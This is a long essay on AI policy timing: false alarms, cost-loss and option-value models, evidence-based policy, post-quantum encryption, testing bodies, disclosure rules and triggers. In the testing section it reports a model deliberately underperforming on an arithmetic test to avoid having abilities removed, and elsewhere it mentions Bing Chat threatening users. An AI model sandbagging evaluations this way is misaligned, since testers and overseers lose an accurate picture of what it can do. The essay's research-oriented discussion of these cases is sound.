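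*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, in four surveys, and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to warnings. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the true figure averaged more than 85%. The true figure did not predict whether people said they had taken precautions, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. These were people's own reports, sometimes of events long past, and people tend to remember acting more sensibly than they did.

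An experiment at the University of Washington suggests that the rate of false alarms matters mainly at the extremes. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more. PreventionWeb presents the experiment as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, but this is true only of the higher rates. Explaining false alarms may also help. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people usually respond as well as before if they understand why a single alarm was false, but that repeated false alarms can weaken their response.

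No study seems to have tested whether a failed warning about AI makes people ignore the next one. The tornado results are a poor substitute, because a tornado warning comes from one agency and proves true or false within about an hour. Warnings about AI come from rival companies, academics and campaigners, often have no date, and can stay unresolved for years.

The history of AI offers only hints that premature alarm has done harm. GPT-2's quiet release may have made warnings about GPT-3 easier to dismiss, but nobody has shown that it did. When critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, they argued mainly about its test results and what other models could do, and American officials still summoned the banks within days. If earlier alarms had reduced trust in AI companies, the loss was too small to stop those officials from acting.

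There is also direct evidence that people keep quiet because they fear looking foolish. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, people imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Their willingness to warn averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale if they could stay anonymous, and 4.56 if they had to give their names. In another, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but smaller one. False alarms may therefore discourage true warnings, though the studies measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

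### Why a prevented harm is hard to score

Some alarms look false because people acted on them. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have failed when the year changed to 2000, and very little went wrong. Countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those countries also used software that foreign companies had already corrected, which makes the comparison less reliable.

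A single case in which no disaster follows is weak evidence about a warning. Suppose an expert gives a disaster a 10% chance, and a government takes a precaution that either does nothing or cuts the chance to 2%. The chance of no disaster is then 90% if the precaution is useless and 98% if it works. If no disaster happens, someone who thought it 50% likely that the precaution would work should now think it about 52% likely that it did.

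The quiet outcome is also only weak evidence against the expert. Suppose the government takes no precaution, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the 10% estimate was right or that there was no danger at all. After one quiet outcome, the observer should still think it 47% likely that the expert was right. After ten independent warnings of this kind, each followed by a quiet outcome, the figure falls to about 26%. A long record can therefore discredit someone who keeps raising alarms, but only if the warnings included probabilities and dates, and few AI warnings do.

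Comparing cases with and without the precaution gives better evidence, when both exist. The Brown University copy of GPT-2 provided one such comparison, and the 2024 elections offer another. Meta said it refused 590,000 requests to make images of the candidates in the month before the American vote. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made such images with few restrictions from August, and openly available programs could make them too. There is still no good evidence that such images changed the result, so safeguards were probably not the main reason the prediction failed.

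There may never be a useful comparison for rarer dangers. Suppliers of synthetic DNA updated their screening programs after Microsoft's researchers showed that the programs could miss AI-designed proteins. If no attacker orders DNA for such a protein, nobody will know whether the update prevented an attack or none was coming. Caviola and colleagues found that even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified when the harm had not occurred, so the researchers may get less credit for their warning if their countermeasure works.

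## How should the cost of acting late be weighed against the cost of acting early?

A government deciding when to act should consider how much harm would come from acting too early or too late, and how much it could still do once it was sure of the danger. A precaution can be worth taking even against an unlikely harm if waiting would leave no time to act, but it is usually better to wait for more evidence when late action would work almost as well as early action. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the answer changes with the circumstances, and is not a basis for deciding what any government should do about AI.

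### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a harm of size L will occur with probability p. Preparing now costs C and removes a share m of the harm. On average, preparing now prevents harm worth p × m × L, so it is better than never acting whenever this amount is greater than C.

Suppose C is 1 and L is 20, in units of $10 million, and m is 0.5. An agency can then spend $10 million to halve a possible loss of $200 million. If it never acts, its average cost is 20p, where p is the probability of harm. If it acts, it pays 1 and still suffers half the loss if the harm occurs, so its average cost is 1 + 10p. The two costs are equal when p is 0.10, and the agency should act when p is higher.

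With a threshold this low, many sensible precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose the agency prepares for ten dangers of this kind, each with a 10% chance, and spends 10 in total. On average, nine of the dangers never arrive, but preparing for the one that does prevents harm worth 10, so the agency breaks even.

The reasoning comes from the cost-loss model in weather forecasting, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. A council deciding whether to salt a road, for example, compares the probability of ice with the cost of salting divided by the loss that ice would cause. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. The simple version of the model leaves out m because it assumes that protection works completely.

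### What changes if the agency can wait

Now suppose the agency can wait until it knows whether the danger is real, and act only if it is. Late action removes only a quarter of the harm, so if the danger is real, the agency pays 1 to act and still suffers a loss of 15. If the danger is not real, it pays nothing. The average cost of waiting is therefore 16p, so acting now is better only when p is above about 0.17.

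If the danger is real, acting late costs 16 and acting early costs 11, so delay costs an extra 5. If there is no danger, acting early wastes 1. Delay is therefore five times as costly as acting needlessly, and the agency should act now if the probability that the danger is real is at least one in six. In general, this threshold is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of delay.

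A false alarm may also make people trust the agency less. If this raises the cost of acting needlessly from 1 to 2, the average cost of acting now is 2 + 9p. The threshold then rises to about 0.29, so the agency needs better evidence before it acts.

If waiting would leave no time to act, the agency that waits suffers the whole harm, as if it had decided never to act. The threshold then falls to 0.10, or to 0.18 when the loss of credibility is included.

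| Situation | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late action removes a quarter of the harm | 1 + 10p | 16p | 0.17 |
| The same, with a credibility cost of 1 | 2 + 9p | 16p | 0.29 |
| Waiting leaves no time to act | 1 + 10p | 20p | 0.10 |
| The same, with a credibility cost of 1 | 2 + 9p | 20p | 0.18 |

Leaving credibility aside, an agency that puts the probability of danger at 15% should wait in the first situation and act in the third. The threshold for acting depends heavily on how effective late action is. It would be 33% if late action removed 40% of the harm, and 11% if late action removed 10%.

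The loss of credibility from false alarms is the least certain number here. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith added a similar idea to the cost-loss model by letting some people ignore a warning. A forecaster should issue a warning as soon as protection is worth its cost if false alarms don't affect how many people comply, but should wait for a higher probability if they make people less likely to comply.

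In the agency's case, people who ignore a true warning suffer 20 rather than 11, a difference of 9. A credibility cost of 1 is therefore about right if one false alarm makes people 11 percentage points more likely to ignore one later true warning. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and it could be much smaller. An agency can also lose trust by keeping quiet about a real danger. If that loss of trust is also set at 1, the threshold falls from 0.29 to 0.25.

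### Option value

Economists use the term option value for what someone gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the agency puts the probability of danger at 12% and ignores credibility. If it had to act now or never, it would act, because the average cost is 2.2 if it acts and 2.4 if it doesn't. If it can wait until it knows whether the danger is real, the average cost falls to 1.92, so the option to wait is worth 0.28.

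Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed one version of the idea in 1974. They considered an owner who can develop land now, or preserve it and decide later. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state.

Suppose development will be worth 10 in the future, while preservation will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. An owner who goes by averages compares 10 with 8 and develops. An owner who waits to learn what preservation will be worth can choose the better use and gets either 10 or 16, an average of 13. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 3. In symbols, if a and b are the values of the two uses and E means the average, the gain is E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b]), which is never negative.

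Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment applies similar reasoning to a company considering whether to build a factory. The factory may look profitable at today's prices, but the company can't get its money back if prices fall, so it may do better to wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches have the same mathematical form. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

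Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) qualified this by showing that the two values are related but not the same. Arrow and Fisher's measures what learning is worth to someone who has already waited, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures what waiting is worth overall. In the 12% example, learning the truth leaves an agency that has waited 0.48 better off, but waiting without learning anything would have left it 0.20 worse off. The difference is the overall value of waiting, the 0.28 above.

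Option value can favour either waiting or acting early. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility. If a power company installs equipment to clean its emissions and the pollution turns out to be harmless, it can't recover the money. That is a reason to wait, but pollution may also do damage that no later policy can undo, which is a reason to act now.

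In Pindyck's basic model, the case for waiting can be strong when the cost of a policy can't be recovered. Society should wait until the damage from each unit of pollution reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires. γ is always above 1 and falls as the future becomes more uncertain, which raises the threshold. The threshold is 1.5 times the ordinary level if γ is 3, and twice that level if γ is 2.

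Both kinds of irreversibility exist in AI policy. Companies can't recover what they spend on complying with a rule that proves useless, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Holding the model back for three months is much easier to reverse, so option value favours a short delay if those months will bring useful evidence and the lost benefits are small.

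### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a closely related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change it easily but can't foresee what it will do. By the time they see its effects, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is mainly about what officials know, while Collingridge's is also about how much they can still change.

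The model represents Collingridge's dilemma as a fall in effectiveness from half to a quarter while the agency waits to learn the truth. Collingridge would add that late action costs more. If its cost doubled to 2, waiting would cost 17p and the threshold for acting early would fall from 0.17 to 0.14.

The lobbying over the AI Act partly fits this pattern. But late control isn't always so hard, as Italy's quick action over ChatGPT showed.

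### Small steps before a large commitment

An agency can also do something small now and decide about the rest later. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models this choice for companies considering AI. A company can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait, and then sees how much AI has improved. Full deployment earns money at once, but the company can't recover the cost, and its system captures only part of the later improvement. Waiting keeps the choice open but teaches the company nothing. A pilot costs a little and builds skills that make later deployment more valuable.

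In one of Tewari's examples, a company expects future AI to be 1.8 times as good as today's, but its system would capture only 20% of the improvement. A pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098, in arbitrary units. If the system could capture 80% of the improvement, full deployment would be the best choice, at 0.358. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment if deploying now would lock the company into a system that soon becomes outdated. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs, and skills tied to one model may soon be useless.

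These results rely on the strong assumptions that there are only two dates, that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, and that a system that is easy to upgrade costs no more than one that isn't. The main model leaves out competitors, and the numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and may hold investments that the argument affects.

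The conclusion needs care when applied to governments, because a government that waits may suffer the harm anyway, whereas a company that waits can decline to buy a disappointing product. The idea of a small early step still applies. Suppose the agency can spend 0.2 now on training staff and rehearsing, which raises the share of harm that late action removes from 25% to 40%. The average cost is then 0.2 + 13p. This is better than plain waiting when p is above about 0.07, and better than full action now when p is below about 0.27. Two officials who put the danger at 10% and 25% could therefore agree on this step.

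The result depends on how well the preparation works. If the same money raised the share only to 27%, the small step would never be the best choice.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) go much further by urging governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend an "almost unlimited" amount on the ability to regulate AI well later. It takes years to recruit experts, build secure testing facilities and establish flexible legal powers, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock argue that the spending would be justified even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted.

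That would be wrong with the numbers used here, because at a 5% chance of danger the small step loses 0.2 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.15. Winter and Bullock's conclusion depends on much higher stakes, because they are considering a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Even then, a government has a limited number of competent people, and those who build one agency aren't available to build another.

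### Does waiting for proof favour inaction?

The model assumes that an agency that waits will learn the truth in time to act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell dispute this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a response to a series of calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Governor Newsom, for instance, insisted on empirical evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

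Casper and his co-authors reply that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Companies that face regulation also benefit from doubt, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for decades. *A Path* has 17 authors, and Casper and his colleagues add that five of them had ties to industry that the article did not disclose.

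Suppose they are right, and only half of real dangers are discovered in time. An agency that waits then suffers the full loss of 20 from the other half, and its average cost rises from 16p to 18p. The threshold for acting now falls from 0.17 to about 0.13.

They propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. This is their best argument, and it fits Fisher's point that waiting has value only for someone who is learning.

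Their historical argument is weaker, because the dangers it cites (tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change) all turned out to be real. A fair test would also include false alarms, where people who asked for more evidence were right. Process rules can also be more burdensome than they seem, as the EU found when it required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. Casper and colleagues accept that documentation is a burden and could lead to stricter rules later, but they answer that those rules would be based on what the documents had revealed.

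The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence mainly for rules that would do serious harm if they were mistaken, and they also called for incident reporting and monitoring. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments should make companies provide the evidence. Casper and colleagues have the better case, since a company has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself.

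### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with much more of the case for early action. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society slowly, because organisations have to build products, change how they work and test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If they are right, governments will have more time to act after a danger becomes visible, and late action would be more effective than the model assumes. If late action removed 40% of the harm, the threshold would rise from 0.17 to 0.33.

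Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some forms of early action have more serious drawbacks than supporters admit. They oppose "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences or bans on downloadable models. They fear this would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a single line of defence. In the model, doubling the cost of action from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 0.17 to 0.29. If restrictions made the harm worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe they might, no probability would be high enough to justify them.

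Instead they recommend resilience, meaning action taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. That would reduce L, or make late action more effective, whatever the source of the danger.

In May 2026, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* made clear that the slow-diffusion argument applies to AI's effect on jobs, not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. When an attack moves as fast as the PaperCut break-ins did, late action achieves little, and the threshold falls back towards 0.10.

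Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models available to everyone are at most a few months behind the best ones, so they argue that restrictions meant to prevent misuse would delay it only briefly and need constant tightening. They also point out that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals, but later backed down. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. But a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to fix software, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions may help in the short run.

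They also concede that governments have been poor at building resilience, because it requires money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies. This weakens their case somewhat, because restrictions should be compared with the resilience a government is likely to achieve, which may be much less than it could achieve in principle.

Their position has also become harder to describe as doubt about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to keep testing for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had produced.

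In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break, such as AI improving itself. This makes clear what could prove the framework wrong. The test may come soon, since several forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

### Where the model fails

The agency in the model knows p. This is reasonable for weather, because forecasters make thousands of predictions and can check how often it rains after a 10% forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise theory to calculate from. Experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

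Such disagreement can reverse the decision. If the threshold is 17%, an official who trusts an expert's estimate of 10% should wait, and one who trusts an estimate of 50% should act. An official who weights the two equally gets 30% and should act, but that result depends on averaging, which the official chose only because it seemed fair. A rough estimate is enough when every plausible figure lies on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise the official can't decide from the model alone, but can use it to identify what to find out next.

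Waiting for more evidence works best when the uncertainty comes from poor measurement. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations soon settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not reveal whether one is coming. They group catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers didn't intend, with the asteroid, because research could show that the true risk is zero. If research can't show that in time, waiting is worth much less.

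The model also adds up everyone's costs as if one person bore them all. Kolt (2024) points out that AI developers are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. If a developer bore the whole cost of preparation, 1, but only a tenth of the harm, 2 out of 20, preparing would halve its loss and save it at most 1. It would therefore gain nothing by preparing, even if the harm were certain. For society as a whole, the same preparation is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10%.

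Officials can have the opposite incentive if they would get the blame for a disaster but face no penalty for a needless rule. Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection, which no value of C fully captures: a restriction burdens people who have done nothing wrong. They think a government owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, even if the total benefits exceed the total costs.

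Finally, the model fails when the harm has no upper limit. If L were 20 million instead of 20, a one-in-ten-million chance would be enough to justify preparing. If L were infinite, as some people say of human extinction, any chance above zero would justify any finite cost. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI could also be unlimited, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the risk if authoritarian states carried on.

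If there are infinite values on both sides, subtracting costs from benefits gives no answer. A government could still ask which course makes catastrophe less likely, but then the ordinary cost of preparing would hardly matter, and the answer would depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

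## Which preparations pay off whether the alarm is early or late?

A preparation is more likely to be worthwhile whether AI progress is fast or slow if it also protects against something other than AI. The best recent example is a new kind of encryption that cryptographers developed to resist quantum computers. In December 2026 it turned out to protect against weaknesses that AI had found in the old kind. Testing bodies, disclosure rules and triggers can also be useful in both cases, but there is less evidence about how well they work.

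### Encryption designed for quantum computers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it agrees with the bank on a secret key for scrambling their messages. It also checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. For decades nearly all websites did both with RSA or elliptic curves, methods that depend on mathematical problems too hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, but nobody has built one that large.

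In 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American standards for civilian cryptography, asked for algorithms to replace those that a future quantum computer could break. Cryptographers then spent years trying to break one another's proposals. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke a promising candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

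AI became relevant to this work in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method proposed to withstand quantum computers. No working system was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing them.

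On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised operators of America's most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to the new cryptographic methods, after AI companies told the government about discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's new standards, which use different mathematics, did not have them.

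Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for much smaller weaknesses than most people would.

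As far as anyone has disclosed, an organisation that had finished switching to the new standards had nothing to fix. This was partly luck, since the designers of those standards were not preparing for AI, and the luck may not last. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method posed no practical threat but left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Outside cryptographers found no danger to systems in use, and NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards.

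Many websites hedge their encryption by combining a key made with the old mathematics and one made with the new, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The hedge is weaker if the same AI systems get better at attacking both. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a million web addresses and found that one such hybrid approach dominates. NIST has also approved one signature method with a different mathematical basis, and in 2025 it chose a backup method for agreeing keys. The NSA wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power so that operators can replace the encryption again.

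### The unfinished switch

Most organisations still have a lot to do on post-quantum security. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of the connections people make to the internet company Cloudflare's network use post-quantum protection for key agreement, but still rely on older certificates without that protection to prove a site's identity.

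It was sensible to change the keys before the certificates, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. Someone who wants to impersonate a bank has to be able to forge its certificate at the time of the attack, so replacing certificates late still works if it is done before then.

Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data are at risk when the time they must stay secret plus the time needed to switch encryption is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose a hospital must keep messages secret for ten years and needs four years to switch. If it started in 2025, its last vulnerable messages would date from 2029 and have to stay secret until 2039, so an attack that became possible in 2040 would expose nothing. Starting in 2028 instead would move those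 dates to 2032 and 2042, and the same attack would expose two years of recorded messages.

Organisations are quickly bringing forward their deadlines for switching to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Cloudflare (2026) has since moved its own from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to take several years, now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. But nearly half of the companies in a security vendor's August survey had nobody in charge of the switch (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration*).

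Rushing would also carry risks. Soghoian fears an upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that it could take down important systems. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Some devices have the old signature checks built into their hardware, so owners may have to replace the devices.

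Disbelief in AI explains very little of this delay, because until July 2026 there was hardly any public evidence that AI could attack serious cryptography. Organisations were slow to act on a warning about quantum computers that was by then more than 30 years old, and AI has made that slowness potentially more harmful.

If neither threat had appeared, much of the money would have been wasted. In 2024 the White House estimated that switching to the new encryption would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. Suppose spending $7 billion would prevent a $60 billion loss. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above about 12%. A 10% chance of a quantum attack would not be enough, but with an independent 5% chance of an AI attack, the chance of at least one is 14.5%. Planners who had considered only quantum computers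 would have undervalued the new encryption.

### Government testing bodies

A government testing body helps officials recognise real AI advances sooner because they no longer have to choose between believing a company and believing its critics. Its staff test models, often before release, on tasks such as breaking into a simulated network.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest record. It was already tracking the growth of AI's hacking abilities five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and its tests then helped show how far the sceptics were right. But nobody has shown that any ministry or company acted sooner because of the institute's work.

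A testing body can help against premature alarm as well as late recognition. The British government gave the institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023. If AI had stopped improving, some of that money would have been wasted, but the tests would have shown that it had stopped, and ministers could then have dropped plans for rules they didn't need.

Government testing of AI also seems politically durable. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but kept the testing body set up under Biden, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

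Unlike the British institute, the EU's AI Office is a regulator that can demand documents and fine companies. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so it has almost no record to judge. It learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and however expert its staff were, they would not have known about an internal test that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Tests can also miss abilities. Mythos failed the institute's simulated industrial site test, for example, but the newer version passed it a month later. In late 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research found that one of Anthropic's models sometimes deliberately did badly on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. A failure therefore shows only that a model did not do the task under those conditions. Testers can reduce the problem by retesting often, giving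 models better tools and more time, and watching for deliberate failure, but they cannot eliminate it.

The tests need constant replacement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years. They recommend secret test questions, some of which change every month, and warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Language models drafted most of the study, and people directed, checked and revised it.

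### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Testing bodies need to know what to test, and companies know most about their own models. The report that Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047 proposes a "trust but verify" approach. Bommasani and colleagues would have companies publish how they acquire data, secure their models and test them before release. Outside evaluators would get legal protection for their work, and whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation. A system for reporting harms after release would help regulators see whether existing law covered a problem.

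California put part of this into SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers must generally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and staff who work on safety can report certain dangers without losing their jobs. If AI turned out to be less dangerous than people feared, the main burden would be paperwork, and the reports would show that little had gone wrong.

The law has weaknesses, however. Its definition of a critical incident mostly involves deaths, injuries or a greater risk of catastrophe, so it may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The whistleblower rules are similarly limited, because the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI staff whose safety warnings executives reportedly dismissed might not have qualified for protection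 unless OpenAI was also breaking the law. The fines are also small for a large AI company. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in September 2026.

The discoveries in cryptography are the best evidence that disclosure can bring quick action. The companies told the government promptly, and the NSA issued detailed advice before the public knew who had found what. But the companies chose to report their findings, and another developer might not have. The secrecy also has a drawback, because administrators who don't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which systems to fix first. That may be worth accepting for a few months if it gives defenders a head start on attackers.

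### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A trigger is an observable result, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action. For example, a government could decide that once any model completes the British network simulation in half of its attempts, public bodies must install urgent patches within two days. Sceptics and believers can agree to this because the sceptics expect never to have to act on it.

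Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, especially whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Labour policy can wait for observed effects, such as job losses or changes in productivity. The record so far supports this. AI's hacking ability led to real attacks within months, while its high benchmark scores have had no large effect on employment.

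A government that waits for job losses before designing any support will be late. In spring 2020 American states had to start paying unemployment benefits to self-employed people under a programme Congress had just created. Many people waited weeks for money, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes totalled $100 billion to $135 billion. Governments can build and test the payment system early, which is fairly cheap, and wait for evidence before paying out. This would also give them a better system for ordinary recessions.

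American unemployment insurance already has a trigger, under a 1970 law. In its basic form, a state pays extra weeks of benefits when unemployment among insured workers is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. By late 2010 unemployment had been high for so long that many states were at risk of failing the second test, although jobs were still scarce. The trigger was useful, but someone had to notice this problem, and Congress had to let states compare with the previous three years instead.

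Triggers for AI are harder to define. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Someone would still have to specify how often the model must succeed and what "substantially" means. METR's estimate of how long a task a model can complete is much higher if the model has to succeed only half the time rather than four times out of five. AI companies can best measure how much of their research AI is doing, but they may not want to publish a figure that invites regulation.

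A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose a countermeasure takes a year to build and AI's ability doubles every eight months. The trigger should then be about 35% of the dangerous level. If ability is actually doubling every 4.7 months, models will go from 35% to 100% in about seven months, and the countermeasure will be five months late. A trigger at 17% would have left the full year. In February 2026 the British institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, so any trigger based on the old estimate needed revising.

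False alarms are a further problem if dangerous models are rare. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it will flag nine dangerous ones and nine safe ones, so half the alarms will be false. The first response to an alarm should therefore be reversible and impose little burden, such as a longer test or a short delay. More burdensome measures should be reserved for models that fail again.

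People may also ignore a trigger once it is met. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Governments also miss their own deadlines, as the White House did with its replacement rules on synthetic DNA. An automatic trigger written into law is harder to ignore, because someone has to take the blame for stopping it. Extra unemployment benefits work this way, but there is no comparable record for AI.

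### Rules that officials can revise

In June 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, replaced its fixed patching deadlines for federal agencies with priorities based on risk. Its 2019 rules had given agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet, and 30 days to fix the next most serious group. From 2021 agencies usually had two weeks to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were using.

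Fixed deadlines made less sense once AI was adding to the patch backlog. If an agency can fix 100 flaws in two weeks and 200 fall due, it will miss half its deadlines, and it can't decide which half to miss from the deadlines alone. Fixed deadlines can also be too long. The PaperCut attacker broke into hundreds of systems within two days of CISA listing the flaws, so a two-week deadline would have come too late to protect them.

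CISA could make this change within three months of the Mythos announcement because it already had the power to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and did not need Congress. The new approach relies more on agencies' judgement, and managers could use that freedom to put off difficult work. There are no good figures yet on whether agencies now fix dangerous flaws sooner.

Other rules have dates for review. From January 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and companies it covers. This fits Bommasani and colleagues' advice that officials should be able to replace the measure behind a threshold, not just the number. The EU's AI Office expects to review its code of practice for general-purpose models at least every two years, which is slow for some risks. At the British institute's latest rate, hacking ability would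 increase about 34-fold in two years, so the office would need to revise parts of the code early if a trigger were reached.

Singapore has avoided the problem by keeping its frameworks voluntary. It published its first in 2019 and a second edition in 2020, then added one for generative AI in 2024 and one for agents in January 2026. The timing has followed the technology more than any fixed schedule. Companies can ignore mistaken guidance with little harm, but they are also free to ignore good guidance. There is little evidence on whether the frameworks have prevented any harm.

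Frequent revision can also disadvantage companies that prepare on time, as the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties did. Announcing review dates well ahead reduces this problem because companies then know when a rule might change.

### Temporary powers that stay

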